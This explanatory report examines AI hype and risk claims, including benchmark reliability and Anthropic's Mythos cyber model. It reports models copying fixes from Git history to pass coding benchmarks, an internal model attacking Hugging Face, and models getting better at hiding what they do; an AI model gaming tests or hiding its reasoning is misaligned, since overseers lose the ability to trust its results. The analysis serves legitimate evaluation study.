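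Thais also understates what AI can do, though not on purpose. Her 2024 paper cites a 2019 source to say that only a handful of prototype self-driving vehicles had been tested on public roads. By 2024, Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. A scholar who specialises in exposing hype has little reason to look for newer evidence that the technology works.

A competitor's commercial interest is easy to overlook when the competitor appears as an outside expert. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an "independent" analysis suggesting that small public models could find many of the same software flaws as Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. A reader replied that AISLE, the firm behind the analysis, sells a system whose value depends on models mattering less than the software around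 them. Another reader defended AISLE, which had been finding real flaws in heavily checked software for months. Like AI companies, AISLE has both a commercial interest and relevant expertise.

Evaluators usually need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, which gives them a reason to avoid criticising the company. This doesn't always stop them, since METR wrote that Anthropic's public wording understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Safety organisations have a reason to overstate the danger, because one that said the danger had passed would struggle to raise money.

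Journalists can repeat both overstatements and understatements. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeat companies' round-number estimates of extinction risk without asking for evidence. He writes for Pull the Plug, a campaign group that asks readers to donate and march, and he overstates his case by saying that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had already described AI as speeding up the company's research, though that is well short of a model redesigning itself without human help.

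### Counting hype

Counting promotional words can't by itself identify overclaiming, because a word like "unprecedented" counts the same whether or not the result had a precedent. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) uses such a count to measure hype in the summaries of academic papers. It counts uses of 139 promotional terms and divides by the number of words in the summary, so a 200-word summary with three of these terms scores 3/200 = 0.015.

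*The Hype Index* (2025) measures each of 15 large information technology companies' share of the news. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia consistently received the most attention. A second version divides a company's share of the news by its share of market value, so a company with 20% of the news and 10% of the value scores 2. Despite its name, the index measures attention, which a company can attract with a good product or a scandal as well as with a boast.

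To measure overclaiming, researchers would have to compare a fair sample of companies' claims with later independent tests. They would also need to count the abilities that companies failed to mention, or they would find only overclaiming.

### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes the seller's boasts as true. For example, a critic who writes that a social media company can control its users' minds is repeating, with disapproval, what the company tells advertisers. LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, praised the essay and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Meta had an interest in people not fearing AI. Vice applied the idea to stories of AI firing nuclear weapons or turning everyone into paperclips.

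Vinsel used "criti-hype" to criticise critics who accept boasts about a technology. Jones and others now use the word for companies' warnings about their own products, which is a different accusation. A critic has fallen for criti-hype only if the boast is false. Showing that a company's warning is advertising requires evidence about why the company made it, or at least about whether it helps sales.

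Accusations of criti-hype can also become outdated when abilities grow quickly. A critic who warned in 2021 that AI would soon write much of a software company's code would have been repeating a boast. Anthropic now tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Vinsel later made a related complaint, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that many academics publicly condemn the harms of technology but then research fashionable inventions that few people use yet. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) still fits that description, though chatbots no longer do.

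This leads to the argument that talk of superintelligence diverts policy from present harms. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes it in general terms, and *AGI Hype*, a forum post, sets it out as a matter of incentives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The post considers four cases and asks how each would turn out for the industry:

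| | Policy concentrates on today's AI | Policy concentrates on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Unclear | Unclear |
| AGI does not arrive | Bad: rules limit the industry's power | Good: today's products face few rules |

If the top row is equally uncertain for both policies, the choice depends on the bottom row, and a company that cares only about profit should encourage officials to think about AGI. Officials would then pay less attention to copyright, transparency and the concentration of power.

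The argument assumes that officials have a fixed amount of attention and that rules written for AGI would leave current products alone, but a duty to test models before release would affect both. The table shows only what the industry gains. The public may have the most to lose in the top row, if AGI arrives and no rules exist for it. One reader of the post objected that they believed AGI predictions were useful hype, but that this didn't make AGI seem any less imminent. The author agreed that policy should rest on research from the whole field rather than company messaging, and conceded that nobody can present evidence on executives' intentions.

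Some opponents of the industry find the accusation of hype unhelpful for other reasons. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, who worry about AI's political uses and its effect on jobs, call the focus on hype "dangerously inadequate".

### Does fear sell?

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be both sincere and advertising. Investors in the world's most valuable companies want to own its most powerful technology, and warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound powerful.

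Some analysts agree that fear does no harm to sales. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, who thinks the danger could even help sales, because if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves. Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P said that the end of civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers feared that talk of danger would backfire by leading the White House to take a share of the company.

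These are a few people's opinions, and they don't all support the marketing theory. If investors ignore talk of extinction, it can't raise the share price much. Paid advertising also appears gentler. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

People who reject the theory that AI warnings are marketing point out that many who give them have no AI product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Elon Musk, who founded an AI company that year, also signed it, so each signer's interests have to be judged separately. Even a professor with no ties to AI companies can gain funding and influence from a warning.

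A second reply is that frightening business customers is an odd way to sell them software. A reader of *Against Credulous AI Hype* added that Anthropic publishes mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover, such as accidentally training a model on its written reasoning in a way that could teach it to hide its thoughts. Sean O'Kane, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, made a similar point about OpenAI after one of its internal models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He said that such incidents make the company seem unable to control its product and don't look like polished publicity, according to a Chinese account of the discussion, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

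Anthropic's stance on safety has also cost it business. Nolan reports that the company refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a risk to national security, which the company is still fighting in court. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus warns investors of possible "political backlash" over its safety positions. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for a principle, but it is little evidence of whether the company sincerely fears extinction, because it concerned how people use AI.

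### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and can't be checked on it. Cheap talk can still inform a listener who wants the same thing as the speaker, as when two drivers tell each other which way they will turn. It becomes less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. Promises about the distant future fit the definition especially well because they are so hard to check. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that forecasts of AGI can attract money for years because nobody can test them yet.

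A costly signal is an action that is worth taking only if the message is true. It must be more costly for someone sending a false message than for someone sending a true one, so expense alone isn't enough.

Suppose a company would gain $100 million in reputation if people believed that its new model was too dangerous to release, but would lose $150 million in sales by withholding it. If the model really is dangerous, withholding it also avoids $80 million in expected damages, so the company gains $30 million overall (100 + 80 − 150). If the model is harmless, the company loses $50 million (100 − 150). Only a company with a dangerous model gains by withholding it, so observers can believe that a withheld model is dangerous.

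Withholding a model fails as a signal of danger if the model isn't ready or the company lacks the chips to serve customers. The company then has no sales to lose, so withholding costs it nothing whether the model is dangerous or harmless. *Against Credulous AI Hype* raises this possibility about Mythos. The signal also fails if the reward for being believed rises to $200 million, because a company with a harmless model would then gain from withholding it too.

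| Conduct | Main cost | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Press release about danger | Almost none | Publicity |
| Restricted launch | Lost sales, if the model was ready | Too few chips, an unfinished product, publicity |
| Paused training run | Idle chips or a later next model | A technical fault, pressure from officials |
| Resignation | Salary, shares not yet earned, contacts | A dispute, a better offer, fame |

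A press release is weak evidence of a company's motive unless it contains facts that others can check. A restricted launch or a paused training run is stronger evidence if outsiders can confirm what the company gave up, such as signed orders it turned away or chips it left idle instead of moving them to another project. Even then, this shows only that the company valued something more than the money. It might have wanted to prevent harm, avoid a lawsuit or please a regulator.

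A resignation is usually better evidence of sincerity than talk about risk. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, distinguished Coxon from executives who talk about risk because Coxon had given up his job over his view. How much someone gives up by resigning depends on facts that outsiders rarely know, including whether the person keeps any shares.

Sincerity doesn't make a forecast accurate. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Ha called this a subjective probability with no calculation anyone could verify. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, judged some of Coxon's statements true, some speculative and some outside his expertise. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, also defended Coxon against false stories about his career and unsupported claims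 that he was a Democratic operative. That defence deserves extra weight because discrediting Coxon would have helped Marcus's side of the argument.

### What changes when a company sells shares

An initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, increases the reward for impressing people. Anthropic began presenting its offering to investors on 10 November with an expected price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it set the price at $83 and offered 980 million shares instead of 825 million. At the resulting valuation of $1.5 trillion, a change of 1% is worth $15 billion to shareholders. Conduct that would normally be too expensive to fake could pay for itself if it raised the share price even slightly.

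Investors were paying mainly for growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called "not good growth" by the company's standards. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year (1.45⁴ ≈ 4.4). The valuation was about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter level, and Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Mowshowitz notes that the founders keep most of the control, which should protect them from impatient shareholders, but the company still has to pay for the computing power.

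This could make Anthropic's pause in general releases expensive. The company announced the pause on 30 November, 11 days after trading began, but the timing is also less flattering because it already had the investors' money.

US securities law, however, discourages companies from exaggerating or hiding risks when they sell shares. It restricts how a company may promote its shares before a sale, and when Anthropic announced its draft filing in June, it gave little more than the bare facts. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a false statement or omits something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a hidden risk came to light and the shares fell from $83 to $60, buyers of all 980 million shares could claim up to about $22.5 billion. Lawsuits over a company's other public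 statements are usually harder to win, because investors must show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless.

Legal liability pushes companies to disclose facts they would leave out of advertisements. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and its exposure to legal claims over the actions of AI agents. The company also told investors that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals it intends, "may decline" because the models are getting better at hiding what they do.

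The same liability encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, because investors sue over missing warnings, not unnecessary ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's filing has 69,800 words on risks and Meta's has 15,600. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't known for warning about human extinction, has 50,400, so the length of a risk section is a poor guide to how worried a company is.

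Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic was in its prospectus. Nolan thought the disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public, since they included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because a warning can be extreme for a prospectus and still milder than what the company's staff say elsewhere. Nolan notes, for example, that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

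Investors bought the shares above the expected price range after reading these warnings. The warnings didn't prevent a successful sale, but nobody knows what the price would have been without them.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus written for the public. The existing prospectus is meant to protect people who buy shares. If it contains a false safety claim and the share price falls, shareholders can be owed a large payment, but a person harmed by the model can't sue under the rules governing the prospectus unless they bought the stock.

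## How often do companies' benchmark scores fail independent tests?

On the simplest kind of benchmark, independent tests usually confirm companies' scores. Epoch AI ran its own tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA, and compared the results with the scores eight developers had reported. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested.

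| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
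| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch's score. A gap usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors, and none of these gaps is larger than one.

Each of the eight tests could miss a small exaggeration that most developers shared, so it helps to pool them. The gaps add up to 5.3 points, an average of about 0.7 in the developers' favour. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is √58.5 / 8, or about 1.0, where 58.5 is the sum of the eight squared standard errors. The true average could plausibly be anything from an understatement of 1.2 points to an overstatement of 2.5. Mistral's figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Without it, the average gap is 1.1 points, which could still be due to chance.

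The comparison would catch large exaggerations but could miss small ones. By Epoch's criterion, Anthropic could have overstated Opus 4.1's score by six points without producing a significant gap. Epoch's standard errors are about the size that drawing 198 questions at random would produce. For a model that gets 73% right, that is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 198) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects both scores alike and does not make them differ.

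Epoch AI also found a clear mismatch on the same benchmark for an older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65%, but Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but can't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

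A public multiple-choice test is also the easiest kind to report accurately. Each question has one right answer, so the tester has few choices, and anyone can repeat the test. If a model saw the questions during training, the developer and Epoch will get the same inflated score. Matching scores are therefore good evidence that the developer reported its result honestly, but weak evidence that the model can do science.

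### The two scores of o3

OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath is the best-known benchmark result that outsiders couldn't reproduce. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. A computer checks the final answer, so a model doesn't have to write a research-level proof. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and o3 solved just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration in December 2024. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model solved only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

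At least two things had changed, and probably three. The released model was different, and Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general. OpenAI may also have given the December version more computing time, or better software for using tools and checking its work. The problem set had grown too. Epoch used 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180.

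If the larger problem set includes the smaller one, the added problems can explain only part of the fall in o3's score. If o3 solved 25% of the original 180 problems, it solved 45, so failing all 110 added problems would still have given it 45/290, or 15.5%. The rest of the fall must come from the model, the computing time or chance. Outsiders can't separate these because they never got the December version.

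OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one above 25% and one of 10% or less. Epoch's result agrees with the lower score, but the higher one made the news. The higher score was probably accurate for a system that OpenAI had run, but customers were wrong if they expected the same performance from the model they could buy.

The episode looked worse because OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions, except for those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed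 that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the withheld problems.

A company that can see the solutions could train its model on them, or choose settings that suit the problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the benchmark, says OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The low score in April is some evidence that it didn't, at least for the released model. A model that had memorised the answers should have solved far more than a tenth of the problems. Epoch later added a harder level, Tier 4, and kept 20 of its problems from OpenAI altogether.

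### Choosing the best of many scores

A company can mislead people with an accurate score by running a test many times and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 66, 70 or 74 on any one run, so its average is 70. If the company runs the test twice, the better score has a 5/9 chance of being 74, a 3/9 chance of being 70 and a 1/9 chance of being 66. Its average is (5 × 74 + 3 × 70 + 1 × 66) / 9, or about 71.8.

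| Number of runs | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 73.9 |

With three runs, the model will on average outrank a better rival that has a true average of 72 and takes the test once, even though nobody has lied about a score.

Scores on real tests can vary even more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one test of tool use 23 times with the same setup and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4%. Part of the variation came from the grader, an AI model that wrote new marking criteria each time. A company that published only the best run would overstate the average by 7.4 points, and a critic who published only the worst would understate it by 11.5.

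Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

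To see how much a company could gain by submitting more than one entry, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on a leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

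Choosing the best version is a normal part of developing a product. The bias arises because the company uses the same votes to choose the winner and to score it. A fresh round of voting on the winner would remove the bias. Singh and colleagues instead recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

Even a fair score helps customers only if it comes from the model they get. Meta admitted that the Arena score it promoted for Llama 4 came from a different version than the one it gave developers. But its GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within one standard error of Epoch's, so a single launch can include both accurate and misleading scores.

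Allowing repeated attempts at each problem also raises scores. In an early test on FrontierMath's hardest level, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight different problems (17%) across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A second attempt helps only users who can easily recognise a correct answer, so which figure matters depends on the user. For a dangerous task, the higher figure may be the relevant one, because an attacker can keep trying.

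### Models that have seen the answers

Contamination means a model's training data included the test questions or answers. It is hard to avoid when a benchmark uses public material. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from public software projects, in which the model gets a description of a real bug and has to fix it. Hidden tests check the result.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one bug description and its fix when given little more than the task's ID number. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, which suggests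 that their scores were inflated, though it is unclear by how much.

Some models found the answers on the test computer, where the testers had left them. Programmers keep a log of every change to a project, called its Git history. If a benchmark asks a model to fix an old bug but includes the full log, the model can read the later fix. VentureBeat reports that the data company Datacurve found this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Datacurve concluded that about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's successes came from reading the fix, while OpenAI's models never did this. If a model scored 60% and 18% of its successes were copied, its score without them would be about 49%. Datacurve has a competing benchmark and checked a fairly small sample, but another company, Poolside, replicated the finding.

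A benchmark flaw can make a weak model look like a breakthrough. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench and attracted wide attention for several days. A developer then noticed that the model had been reading solutions in the project history.

Some developers now look for the problem themselves. In November 2026, *Maco-RL* reported that its models had copied fixes during training and testing, in one case from a leftover copy of the finished program. The researchers removed the histories and copies they found. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hid the history and blocked access to the code-sharing site GitHub in its own runs of SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the standard version may still have the flaw and that stronger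 models might get around the new barriers.

### Faulty tests that make models look weaker

Benchmark errors can also make models look less capable than they are. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It had earlier estimated 7%, as it noted in an analysis of how many problems were within models' reach. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as deleted. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4.

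If every faulty problem had a wrong official answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. Because the test marked some correct answers wrong, both of o3's disputed scores, 10% and 25%, were probably too low to reflect its ability.

The size of the effect on any one model is less certain. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5% and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. This is possible but would require a lot of luck. A score of 35% on the old version's 48 private problems means the model solved 17. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and deleted seven, leaving 41 private ones. Even if GPT-5.5 kept all 17 successes and gained all 12 corrected problems, it would reach only 29/41, or 71%. The two scores come from different reports, so different settings or chance probably explain some of the rise.

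The SWE-bench audit found that contamination inflated scores, while faulty tests lowered them. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that o3 didn't reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions, so it rejected working solutions that used another name. The faulty tasks, about 82 of them, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the record at the time of 80.9%. A reader who saw scores levelling off could have wrongly concluded that AI progress in programming was slowing.

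OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Most of the faults make correct solutions fail, but some tests are so lax that incomplete solutions pass. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass the broken tasks, the best possible score would be about 70%, so models must have passed some of them. They could have passed because the tests were lax, because they guessed unstated requirements correctly, or because they knew the original fix.

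Replacing a faulty test can change which company appears to be ahead. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's benchmark in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index.

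### Agent tasks

The evidence is weaker for agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Most programming and cyber benchmarks use such tasks. Testers must choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On GPQA Diamond, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a difference that could have been chance.

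Scores on agent tasks also depend more on how researchers count successes. *Rollout Cards* (2026) applied different counting rules to the same recorded answers. This changed GPQA scores by 1 point, but it changed scores on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench by 16.9 points and reversed the order of two models. On MLE-Bench, where models compete in old data-science contests, a company could accurately report either 34.2% or 13.3% for the same entries, depending on whether it counted any above-average result as a success or only a gold medal.

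Some discrepancies remain even when the developer helps the tester. The developers of OpenSWE, a programming model, reported 62.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested the public model with settings supplied by OpenSWE's developers and measured 44.0% on 100 of the tasks. If those 100 were chosen at random, the standard error would be about 5 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. The 100 tasks may have been harder than the full set, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the difference.

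Independent testers can also be wrong. Many outsiders test openly available models through hosting companies, some of which cut answers short or return errors. When Epoch ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, the score ranged from about 80% to below 40%. A tester who used a bad host could mistakenly accuse the developer of doubling its score.

The broadest comparison from 2026 uses a database of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built for *Evaluation Cards*, a project to make test reports easier to interpret. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, only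 7.2% showed such a difference.

Neither figure is a failure rate for companies' claims, because the threshold counts differences in both directions and ignores chance, and the organisations that disagreed may not include the developer. The comparison does show how rarely anyone can check a score. In the 180 combinations where both the developer and an outsider reported a score, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

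Companies' comparisons with their rivals are often even harder to interpret. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used different test conditions. Only eight reports included any test by a third party.

The available evidence suggests that the distortion comes mainly from what people infer from scores. GPQA results are mostly reproducible, and Epoch's result for o3 matched the lower of OpenAI's two figures. A contaminated model or one that copies a fix really does get the score its developer reports. But it is a mistake to infer from that score that the model can solve new problems equally well, or that the version on sale will perform like the one in the demonstration. The evidence is weaker for agent tasks, which have had too few independent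 tests to estimate how often the reported scores are wrong.

### Safety tests

Safety benchmarks look better in the same database, where only 0.8% of their results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. But the database contains only published results, and many of the tests that matter most for a release decision are private. For example, when a company tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, outsiders may have no score to look up or try to reproduce.

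Faults in ordinary benchmarks can also affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses coding results when it applies its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, and it warned in July that flawed tests could misrepresent the case for a model's safety. A model can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed if a test rejects correct solutions, or above one it hasn't reached if it has copied the fixes.

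## Was the danger of Claude Mythos overstated?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software to release to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model "demonstrates a leap" in finding software flaws and in exploiting them, which means using a flaw to break in or do damage. It said that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at both. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, with possibly severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

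Because of this claim, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had models as good. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and said it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

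The claim has three parts that need separate evidence: that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, that it was much better at exploiting them, and that a general release would have been dangerous.

### What outsiders could check in April

At first outsiders could check very little. In Anthropic's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. They admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of their reports on flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document that identifies it like a fingerprint. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the company had the same report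 in April, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

The most informative evidence was a comparison with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company had both models try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also reported that hired experts had checked 198 of Mythos's flaw reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. They acknowledged that they were extrapolating from those 198 reports to thousands of others.

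In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic said. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought the claim "smells overhyped", because nobody outside could evaluate the model or tell how much humans had helped it. Marcus still credited Anthropic with restraint and concluded that governments should oversee such releases, since outsiders couldn't separate a real warning from advertising.

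In April, the security firm VulnCheck searched the public register of software flaws and found only one that explicitly credited Project Glasswing. It was too early to tell from this whether Anthropic had exaggerated, because its policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to its developer and publishing the details. Even if its claims were accurate, almost none of the flaws would have been public yet.

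### Exploiting flaws

By June there was enough outside evidence for a proper review. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that line, meaning it scored what the trend predicted for a model released seven months later. The size of the jump is uncertain (the 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months), but even the low end is well above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

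The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

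The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders watching the network, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already given it access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test may have understated the model's abilities, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing effort.

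### Why early comparisons misled

In the weeks after the launch, some people cited scores to argue that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons the scores were misleading.

There were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger one on 7 April. When AISI tested the stronger version in May, it completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial control system simulation in 3 of 10. The early version had never completed the industrial simulation. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took the results to mean that the model had apparently gained new abilities since its launch, but the partners had been using the stronger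 version all along. With only ten attempts per version, chance could also explain the rise from three successes to six on the company network.

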